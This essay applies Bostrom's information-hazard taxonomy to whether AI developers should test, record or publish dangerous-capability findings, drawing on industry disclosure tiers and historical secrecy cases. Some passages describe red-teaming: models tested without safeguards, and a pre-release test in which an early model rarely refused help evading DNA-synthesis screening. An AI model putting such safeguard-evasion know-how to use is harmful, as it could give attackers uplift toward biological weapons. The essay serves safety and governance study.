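# Information hazards as a reason not to investigate or record dangerous AI capabilities

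## What is an information hazard?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in a 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* and a 2011 paper with the same title, and writers on biological security and artificial intelligence have since adopted it. AI developers, the experts who test their models and the governments that oversee them may cite an information hazard as a reason not to look for a dangerous ability in a model, not to record what they found, or not to publish it. This is sometimes a good reason, but it is also convenient for companies, because they don't have to explain bad results that were never recorded.

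### An invented case

Suppose a company called Harrow is three weeks from releasing a new language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A biologist on its staff has been letting a new lab assistant use the model at work, and she notices that the model catches the assistant's mistakes about as well as she does. The assistant asked it nothing dangerous, but the biologist thinks the same help might get an untrained person a good part of the way to a biological weapon. Harrow has never run a test that would show whether it could.

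Harrow can run such a test or leave its suspicion untested. If it runs the test, it can record the result in full, record a vaguer version, or only discuss it among four people. If a document exists, Harrow can publish all of it, publish part of it, or keep it confidential. Somebody at the company will point out that a detailed account of a successful test would help a reader who wanted to misuse the capability. Somebody else will realize that a positive result would delay the release, but may not say so.

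This company is hypothetical, but the case is close to real ones. In 2025 several AI companies released models with stronger safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment.

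### Bostrom's definition

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes harm caused by false information.

Information has to be true to count as an information hazard. Bostrom set aside falsehoods, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because most of the ways they hurt people are obvious. So if Harrow's testers blundered, and the model is in fact useless to a novice, their report is not, strictly, an information hazard. But it can be hazardous to learn what a text says or what someone believes, even when the text or the belief is wrong. In one of Bostrom's examples, a man obeys every word of a scripture that, unknown to him, commands him to drink sea water. The command is bad advice, but the scripture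 does contain it, and learning this could hurt him. In the same way, it would be true that Harrow's experts believed the model could help with a weapon, and an attacker might act on their belief.

An information hazard is also only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, noted in a guide to the concept that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. When nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group preferred the term "potential information hazard", and it advised against calling all biological research, for instance, an information hazard. Harrow's biologist has a specific reason for her worry, unlike a manager who says only that biology is a sensitive subject.

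Harrow considers *dissemination* the most important word in Bostrom's definition. Early in his paper, Bostrom described his subject as the harm that "the discovery and dissemination of true information" can do, but his definition a few lines later includes only dissemination. On that wording, a fact that one person learns and never shares is hazardous only to the extent that it might get out. Discovery matters because it creates something that can leak, a link Bostrom himself made when discussing military research. Anyone who uses the definition to argue against investigating a question must still add a premise about how likely the answer is to leak.

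### Six ways for information to travel

Bostrom classified information hazards in two ways. The first is by the form in which the information passes from one person to another, which he called the mode of transfer.

A *data hazard* comes from specific data. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it. Even if Harrow removed every method and score from its report, the remaining statement that the model can help a novice would still be an idea hazard.

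An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one already in print. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, so anyone who singles out a few strong ones makes the search easier. If a country's experts talk constantly about defence against viruses, they suggest to an enemy that viral weapons are worth a look. He therefore wrote that it would be a mistake to assume that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm. But clumsy attempts at silence also draw attention. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

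The other modes depend less on what a message contains. A *template hazard* arises when people copy an example, such as when someone unknowingly picks up a bad role model's habits. Firms copy one another's processes and structures in a similar way. A *signaling hazard* arises when an act reveals something about the person who performs it. Some subjects attract cranks, so serious academics may avoid them for fear of looking like cranks, leaving important research undone. Harrow would send a signal by hiring biosecurity experts at short notice, whatever they went on to find. An *evocation hazard* arises from how something is described. A vivid description can set off psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

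### Sorting the hazards by their effects

Bostrom's second classification sorts hazards by the damage they do, so the same leak can be a data hazard by its form and an enemy hazard by its effect. This classification has more than twenty types, of which eight are relevant to a company like Harrow. The others include hazards such as the risk of learning the result of a football match before watching it.

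An *enemy hazard* exists when an opponent who obtains some information becomes stronger and so more threatening. Bostrom's main example is military research, where a country may develop a weapon, lose the design to spies or leaks, and face that weapon in the next war. He drew an argument for restraint from this. If a country already has a great lead in weapons, and secrets leak faster as the lead widens, more research may leave the lead unchanged and bring both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. He also gave the opposing argument, that the leader's discoveries will eventually leak but a steady stream of new ones will keep it ahead. Which argument holds depends on how fast secrets leak, and he offered no general figure for that.

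A *competitiveness hazard* can arise without ill will, as when a rival applicant gets a job because they know more. Bostrom treated the *intellectual property hazard*, the risk that another firm will obtain a company's protected knowledge, as a special case. Harrow's test report might well describe how Harrow trained the model or got it to perform at its best, and competitors would want those details for reasons unrelated to weapons.

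A *knowing-too-much hazard* is a risk to the person who has the information, because having it can make them a target. After Stalin's wife killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis, and people who knew otherwise were in danger. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in a trial that was supposedly about something else. The stakes at Harrow are lower, but a company lawyer who would rather not have a certain result on file has a similar worry.

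*Norm hazards* arise when true information weakens norms that people follow because they expect others to follow them. Honesty, for example, benefits people when corruption is rare but puts them at a disadvantage when it is widespread, so accurate news of others' corruption can turn a mostly honest society into a corrupt one. Similarly, if AI developers learned that a respected rival had quietly skipped its safety tests, this accurate news might make skipping them normal.

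An *information-burying hazard* is the risk that irrelevant material will hide what matters. Bostrom mentioned legal defence teams that answer a demand for documents with so much archive material that the prosecution cannot find the incriminating ones before the trial. Readers can miss an alarming paragraph in a very long safety report in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it.

Bostrom also described the *embarrassment hazard*, the risk that someone will suffer distress or lose reputation when awkward facts about them come out. Reputation makes up much of the value of many firms, and he noted that embarrassments can cost them billions of dollars. Exposure can also make people less frank. He cited a study of the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of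 their meetings. He also gave the less creditable example of a student who needs to think himself clever and puts off revising until the night before an exam, so that a bad mark will prove nothing about him. Harrow could likewise put off testing its model properly, so that a bad result would prove nothing about it.

Finally, a *development hazard* comes from progress in a whole field, when new knowledge gives people capabilities with bad consequences. Unlike an enemy hazard, it does not depend on an existing rivalry. Bostrom's category includes technologies that a wide range of individuals, groups or states could abuse. Harrow's model seems to fit, because whoever downloads it could abuse it. Bostrom's central example is the atomic bomb. He did not condemn the physicists who built it, many of whom feared that Hitler would build one first. But he reported that one of them, Richard Feynman,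 later thought he had failed morally by not reconsidering once that fear had gone. Bostrom thought that a scientist before the war could perhaps be excused for assuming that nothing very bad would come of basic research, but that the same attitude would more likely be a culpable failure of responsibility in scientists today, who have seen what happened.

### Whose hazard?

Each type on this list is a hazard to somebody, but who that is varies by type. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal in hiding. It can be good if the police learn his address and arrest him, and Bostrom would not normally count the chance of this as a risk. For the criminal, however, the possibility that someone will report his location is an information hazard.

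The term therefore reveals very little about how serious the harm would be or who would suffer it. Bostrom's term applies equally well whether Harrow's report leaks and a stranger uses it to kill people, or the leak only gives Harrow's chief executive a week of bad press. A company that cites "information hazard" as its reason for not publishing still hasn't said which type it means or who would be harmed. Convergence Analysis noted that some people make a different mistake and use the term only for information that harms whoever learns it. The cases most worth worrying about are those in which the knowledge harms other people.

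The danger also depends on who receives the information. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied Bostrom's definition to biology and observed that the same biological fact can be hazardous if a rogue state learns it and harmless if a would-be terrorist learns it but lacks the money, equipment or practised skill to use it. Only an organisation the size of a state could use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. They added that the people who produce hazardous information are often not the people who would misuse it, and have different incentives. Harrow's biologist has no wish to hurt anyone, but that is no evidence that her findings are safe.

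### What Bostrom did and did not recommend

Bostrom's paper is a catalogue of harms that information can cause. He did not try to establish how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the many benefits of information, and he wrote that anyone who wanted a considered view on policy would have to take up those questions first. Citing Bostrom can therefore show that a kind of harm exists, but not that the harm in Harrow's case is larger than what people would gain from knowing.

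He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. Even after counting every hazard in full, society may invest too little in gathering and sharing information, and ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. People can tolerate some information risks and insure against others.

When a hazard does call for action, people have options besides censorship and secrecy. They can put less effort into discovering and spreading certain kinds of information, or release more information if the danger comes from a partial picture. They can also present the same facts in a safer format and context, or change the surrounding policy. For example, if patients know more about their health risks than insurers do, the insurance market may suffer. Publicly funded universal health care removes that problem without hiding any information.

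Harrow's more nervous managers would prefer to discover less. Bostrom's example of that choice is a person who avoids reviews of a film because they don't want to know how it ends. There may be good arguments for not testing a model, but this example isn't one of them. The filmgoer makes the choice and bears all of the hazard, whereas Harrow would make the choice and strangers would bear most of the risk either way, from a leaked result or from a dangerous model that nobody had tested.

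Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He closed with two possible responses to information hazards and did not choose between them.

One response to information hazards is to give up the unconditional admiration for truth that universities profess. Society would then think harder about which fields of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to obstruct. Scholars tend to believe their own field deserves support, so people from outside it would have to join in these decisions, and democratic preferences might have more influence on the direction of research.

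The other response starts from the great benefits of pursuing knowledge and the dangers of curbing free inquiry. Someone who takes this view can admit that true information sometimes does harm and still hold that enlightenment leaves people better off on balance. Bostrom mentioned that this view often comes with the hope that technology will make society, including those who watch over it, so transparent that the worst misuses become impossible. He added that perhaps the strongest reason for refusing all exceptions is itself an information hazard, called a norm hazard, because habits of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile and each convenient exception weakens them.

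Neither response gives much support to a company settling the question alone and in private, because the first has outsiders help decide what deserves study and the second gives the company no special right to withhold information.

### Testing, recording and publishing

Harrow would be testing for a dangerous capability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill is therefore not automatically dangerous. A dangerous capability evaluation has to specify the harmful outcome, the person attempting it and what that person already has, then identify which obstacle the model removes and estimate how much risk it adds beyond the tools already available.

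Study results show that a model's skill is different from the danger it poses. In one study that CSIS described, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Yet a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models are more capable, so its result is less reassuring now. Evaluators still have to measure how far AI help with writing a good protocol carries over to completing the laboratory work.

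Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in several ways in 2026. It ran automated tests on set tasks, had specialists play the attacker and rate the model's help (expert red teaming), and measured how much the model adds to what people can do (uplift trials). Much of this work used an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because an ordinary model often refuses dangerous requests and so scores below its real ability.

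Even this much effort did not produce a clear answer to the question Harrow faces. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. The company wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, and it treats its recent models as though they do. Its experts also disagreed. Two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could stand in for scarce world-class expertise in developing new weapons, and it judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach that one.

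The company reached the same verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high a score would have changed it. The difficulty extends beyond this company. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

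Harrow's choice about whether to run such a test is separate from its choices about what to do with the result, although discussions of information hazards tend to treat them as one. *Investigating* means finding out something that nobody at the company knew. *Recording* means putting the finding into a lasting form, so that colleagues, auditors or a successor can check it after the people who ran the test have left or forgotten. *Publishing* means passing it to readers the company does not choose. Only publishing is plainly dissemination in Bostrom's sense. A record creates a potential for dissemination, since thieves can steal a file and courts can demand one. An investigation without a record still creates some potential, though less, because those who took part can remember the finding and tell others.

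In practice, companies already treat investigating, recording and publishing as separate decisions. Anthropic tests its models, then reports on them in a "system card" for each new model and a periodic risk report covering all of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was published with redactions, and its introduction has a section on their scope. The company had therefore investigated and written down its findings, but withheld some of the text from the public.

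The choices also differ in how easily Harrow can undo them. It can publish withheld findings next year, but it cannot take them back after that. It can run a skipped test next month, but the model will be in use by then. If it tests without keeping a record, it may later be unable to prove what it knew or repeat the test. Lewis and colleagues recommended that scientists try to anticipate a hazard before starting the work, because people decide less well once the results exist and are about to be published. For Harrow, that would mean deciding who may see a test's results before running the test.

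## Which findings about AI capabilities can be hazardous, and to whom?

Harrow cannot sensibly make that decision for its report as a whole, because an attacker would learn far more from some parts than from others. A full account of a dangerous capability evaluation would contain the research question, a threat model, the test items, the model's outputs, the method testers used to get the model's best performance, the score and the model's name. It might also describe an unfixed weakness in the model's safeguards.

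### What an attacker would learn

The *research question* is usually the safest part. AI companies already say publicly that they test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, so Harrow would reveal almost nothing by admitting it had asked. The question becomes an idea hazard only if it involves a route to harm that few people have thought of.

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a sample threat model that a company could publish. It describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, who would struggle with specialised laboratory work. An attacker would gain little from that description. A complete threat model would set out the steps of an attack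 and identify the ones at which most people fail. Those details are a data hazard, and singling out that route is an attention hazard. People outside the company would bear the harm from both.

Test questions are a data hazard if the experts who wrote them included dangerous knowledge. The model's answers are more hazardous when they are correct, since a correct answer to a question about making something is a set of instructions. McCaslin and colleagues showed how a company could still publish an example. They invented a question and answer, removed the organism and the steps of the procedure, and left in the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. A reader can still see that the test requires a long laboratory plan, which is much harder than recalling a fact.

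*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it software tools or training it further. An attacker with access to the same model could copy the method and use it to harm strangers. A competitor could also copy it, which would harm Harrow.

A high *score* is an idea hazard even though it contains no instructions, because it shows that an AI model can do the task. An attacker who also learns the *model's name* knows where to look for help. That matters much more if anyone can download the model than if every user has to get past its safeguards. Companies do publish such findings. For example, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, can give significant help to well-resourced attackers. A bad score is also an embarrassment hazard for the developer.

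An *unfixed weakness*, such as a reliable way around the safeguards, is the most immediately useful thing an attacker could find in the report. It is an enemy hazard that mostly ends when the developer repairs the fault, unlike a published recipe, which nobody can repair.

McCaslin and colleagues gave three examples of information that could be a security risk: detailed help with acquiring a weapon, detailed help with a critical part of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. All of these would appear in test items, outputs or a complete threat model. The number of questions in a test and the margin of error on a score reveal no such information, so a company would need a reason other than security to withhold them.

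### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The best-known attempt to turn this kind of sorting into rules comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the next year, according to the news items in its *Publications* list. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, issued in March 2025, assigns each part of a biological evaluation to one of three audiences. One is "trusted networks", which include government agencies, vetted researchers and other AI developers. Another is "private", which means the people responsible for guarding against the model's risks, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. An asterisk marks an item whose audience may change with the result.

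| Audience | Item | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State it clearly |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the field, and perhaps the subfield |
| Public | High-level methods | Describe the type of test and give one example question, minus hazardous details |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Report them in full |
| Public | Participant profile | Describe participants' expertise and training |
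| Public | Models tested* | Name them, without drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones |
| Public | Task examples* | Publish harmless ones |
| Public | Analysis methodology* | Explain how testers calculated the results |
| Public | Key high-level findings* | Give accuracy, general risk level and human performance |
| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Report them in full |
| Public | Study limitations | Admit doubts about statistical power, bias and generality |
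| Trusted networks | Full threat models* | Share with key experts, but keep the gravest mostly private |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Share new techniques and sensitive or proprietary material |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis* | Share the reasoning from test results to real-world risk |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements* | Share how testers raised the model's performance |
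| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities* | Tell only those who need to know, until a fix or a set date |
| Private | Training data | Keep the data that improved the model's biology scores private |
| Private | Private datasets | Share only with developers, evaluators and security bodies that need them |

Eight of the eighteen items have an asterisk. One is the model's name, which Harrow should normally publish, but the Forum would have Harrow leave it out if the test uncovers an exploitable fault that could greatly increase biological risk. The advice changes again if the model is already on the market, because outside security experts can then help to limit the damage. Harrow could also disclose a vulnerability in stages. It could first tell its trusted contacts that some model has a fault, without identifying the model or the method, and then tell more people after repairing the fault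 or after a fixed period such as 12 months.

In late 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found a weakness in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio was testing whether the model would help someone get around the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, while previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) made the episode public about two weeks after the release.

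When disclosure rules depend on the results, withholding details can reveal that the results were worrying. If Harrow always names its models and then issues one report without a name, readers will guess why. The Forum's footnotes make this harder to avoid because they also allow developers to be vaguer about the subfield and the participants if the results are worrying. A company could avoid this by fixing the contents of its public report before the test, but it would then have to leave out details that may turn out to be harmless, in case the results are worrying.

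### Who has to prove what

The Forum would widen the audience only with "high confidence" that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. There is a good case for this rule because Harrow cannot undo a publication, and the mistake would be enormous if the information helped someone start an epidemic.

Still, the rule is lopsided because it requires people to show that publishing is safe but not to justify withholding. Applied strictly, it would also forbid publishing nearly everything, because even a public idea can be an attention hazard, and hardly anyone can be highly confident that a report won't draw attention to one. The Forum does not apply it strictly: it accepts "minimal" hazards in the public tier and recommends naming a vulnerable model that is already public, even though this may increase the hazard.

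Under the rule, disagreement among experts can be a reason to restrict information, as happened with elicitation methods. According to a footnote, many experts think developers should publish these methods, but too few agreed for the Forum to put them in the public tier, so it put them in the tier for trusted networks. The Forum does suggest publishing something less exact, such as the hours testers spent. McCaslin and colleagues, by contrast, ask for a public description of the elicitation techniques, with an exception for sensitive details.

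McCaslin and colleagues point out that governments and outside experts need good evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. Withholding that evidence can keep it from attackers, but it looks less cautious when the public is already using the model and nobody outside the company can check whether the test was any good.

The Forum would keep training data private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards". Misuse would harm strangers, while the loss of a trade secret would harm the company. Each may be a fair reason for silence, but they call for different remedies. A company could safely share a trade secret with a government laboratory that has no commercial interest, but not with a rival developer, even one with excellent security. When a company gives both reasons at once, a reader cannot tell whether it would still withhold the data if only one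 applied. The Forum does say that developers may want to disclose that they left out certain data, such as virology, which is the fact about training data that reflects best on them.

Researchers outside the industry also blur security risks with risks to a company's reputation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argued for giving outside testers more access, but their discussion of "security risks" included the damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, more carefully separated the concern that a test question will help an attacker from the concern that it will end up in a future model's training data and spoil the test. They thought companies could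 usually address the first by redacting and the second by publishing a single example.

The Forum represents the companies whose disclosures it is classifying, and it describes the tiers as preliminary thinking across its member firms. The tiers may still be right, and few outsiders know the material as well as these companies do. But the companies benefit whenever a doubtful item goes to a smaller audience, so the high bar for publication deserves more suspicion than one set by, say, a public health agency.

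In some respects the members have published less than their own tiers allow. Reed and colleagues examined three reports, among the most detailed of their time, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued between April and June 2025, just after the tiers came out. None included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark, although the Forum recommends one. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons too vaguely for readers to tell whether it tested memory or planning. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but left out the scores of human experts. The Forum considers publishing such scores unlikely to add to the risk, so an information hazard is a poor explanation for leaving them out. When Reed and colleagues added the scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three,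 though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have revised the tiers. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) still called them preliminary, and its publications list had no new version by September 2026. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) covers a related subject.

### What OpenAI withheld about hacking

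Practice has changed, and it differs between biology and computer security. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a supervised laboratory test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more hours to break into the official release.

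OpenAI published those times, the name of its model and an outline of the set-up, including the software tools and the maximum number of AI assistants working together. It withheld the names of the products, their detailed configurations and the mechanics of the attacks, because some systems might still be unpatched. It also published Astra's score of 10 on a set of 22 hacking challenges, but did not identify the software involved while its makers worked on repairs. The harm from a leak would fall on the makers and users of that particular software, and most of the hazard should pass once users install the fixes. Hazards from biological findings do not expire in this way, which is a reason to be stricter about them.

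OpenAI gave a vaguer reason for withholding part of its account of Astra's safeguards. The card summarises a longer internal report that contains details unsuitable for the public, "such as" information that attackers might use. Most people would accept that example as a reason to withhold details, but "such as" allows for other reasons that OpenAI did not list.

### When the model fails the test

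An *inability claim* is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a company usually makes one to support a release. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness about every item in the tiers when a company makes such a claim. If testers have found the capability absent, their evidence should contain less hazardous information, and outsiders must be able to check a claim that the public's safety depends on. This view deserves more prominence than the Forum gives it, since the brief mentions it only near the end and does not build it into the tiers.

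If Harrow's model fails, an attacker who reads the full report gets wrong answers, an elicitation method that did not work and the name of a model to avoid, which may save him a little time. Other readers need more evidence for a negative result than for a positive one, because a single success shows that a model can do a task, while repeated failures may show only that the testers prompted the model badly. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside testers often get limited access, little information and only days to work, which makes it easier to miss a capability.

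Details that a company might leave out can greatly change what a test score means, as two OpenAI results show. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly on a test of practical laboratory know-how, well below the expert mark of 80%. But it had declined to answer many questions fully, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, so a reader who saw only the 63% would have underestimated the model. OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor o1, but OpenAI had used an easier format in which only one answer was correct. Reed and colleagues reported that when SecureBio used a harder format, which it recommended only after OpenAI's report came out, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a difference the easier format had not shown.

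So if Harrow announces that its model cannot help a novice, it has little excuse for citing an information hazard to withhold the pass mark, the format of the questions or how it treated refusals. OpenAI published this kind of evidence for Astra's more advanced biological abilities. It used harmless substitute tasks, such as predicting how mutations change the behaviour of a well-studied human protein, where Astra scored 0.40 against a provisional danger mark of 0.60. Astra stayed on the safe side of the mark in all four tasks. Critics can dispute the marks or the choice of tasks because OpenAI published both.

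Evidence that a model is safe can still help an attacker. If Harrow claims that its model is safe because safeguards stop it from helping, not because it lacks the ability, the evidence includes how those safeguards work and where they nearly failed, which an attacker would want to know. A claim of inability also depends on a threshold. Harrow's model might fail to finish a task but get the hardest step right, and that one output would be as dangerous as if the rest had been correct. An elicitation method that failed on this model might also succeed on a stronger one next year.

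The clearest exception is a test whose contents are dangerous even if the model does badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the description at length. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without special knowledge might. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights, but it published the experts' judgment that the model "shows weakness" and struggles to devise creative or novel threats.

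OpenAI is claiming an inability without publishing the evidence, and it is probably right to withhold the specific findings. An idea that fails to impress an expert can still point an attacker in a useful direction, and the experts' notes on why it fell short might be more dangerous than the idea itself. The claim is also consistent with the rest of OpenAI's assessment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company rated the model "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident.

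The reason OpenAI gave does not justify everything it left out, however. The passage Turner quoted omits how many attempts the experts made, how long they spent, whether they agreed and what a strong performance would have looked like. An attacker could do little with these details, but without them a reader cannot check the claim of "weakness". If material is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. OpenAI's rule that no details of this exercise go beyond the testing group seems to prevent even that.

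## Does keeping dangerous knowledge quiet prevent harm?

OpenAI's silence about its experts' ideas depends on the premise that attackers will do less harm if they never see the notes. Past attempts at secrecy offer some evidence about this, but it is hard to interpret. When no harm follows, it is difficult to tell whether secrecy prevented it or was never needed.

### The graphite secret

In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to stop laboratories outside the dictatorships from publishing work on nuclear chain reactions. Under the plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

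Szilard's plan nearly worked, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with a majority. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and a mistaken news report had persuaded them that Americans had already published the main result. That April they published an estimate of how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

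This is good evidence that a publication can prompt a rival to start work, but weaker evidence that silence would have prevented the German programme, since the discovery of fission was already public. Niels Bohr went along with Szilard's plan but doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

A year later Szilard succeeded in keeping one measurement unpublished. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made by the ton, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, made the same request, and Fermi kept the result secret.

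In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it was unsuitable for a reactor. German physicists turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's graphite measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also attributes "profound consequences" to Bothe's test.

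Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. Its corrected neutron absorption was 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest graphite in Fermi's 1942 reactor. Much of that difference came from the unusually clean Pennsylvania petroleum coke the Americans used. Germany's leading graphite maker had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of every kind of coke. By February 1942 the German army knew that boron had affected Bothe's result, but it gave up on graphite anyway because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

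If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's number what was wrong with their graphite but would still have had no better graphite. That seems a strong argument about 1942, but it is less decisive about 1940, when the number would have reached Germany months before Bothe's test and somebody might have searched harder for a source of purer graphite as a result. However, Werner Heisenberg had already predicted almost exactly the value Fermi found, so the number would only have confirmed a German estimate, and nobody can know what the programme would have done with that confirmation.

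Secrecy also kept Fermi's result from physicists in Britain, where it could have corrected the prevailing view of carbon. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and Weart reports that the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

### What al-Zawahiri learned from his enemies

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme is a case where no information was withheld, though some people think it should have been. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote to the head of its military committee about chemical and biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", since its enemies kept worrying aloud that they were easy to make. A journalist later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting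 al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it at length and suggests that al-Zawahiri may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

Al-Zawahiri's account plainly describes an attention hazard, and Lewis and colleagues cite the episode as a case of American concern prompting a terrorist programme. Others explain the programme differently. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's formal structure, dating from the early 1990s, included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) treats the programme as the result of a longstanding ambition, which Osama bin Laden called a religious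 duty. These accounts could all be partly true, since a group that wanted any weapon of mass destruction might still have needed somebody to point it towards biology.

The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri dismissed its first scientist in 2000, after he failed to obtain the materials he needed. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and abandoned the laboratory when American-led forces arrived in late 2001. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the work had been further along than intelligence agencies had believed. But CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes the weapons terrorists tried in those years as crude and not very lethal.

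So al-Zawahiri seems to have picked up from his enemies the largely false belief that these weapons were easy to make. His enemies were in fact frightened, which was useful to him. If officials had kept quiet, al-Qaeda might have started later or not at all, or it might have read the same books anyway. The message lists several books and journals that al-Zawahiri wanted.

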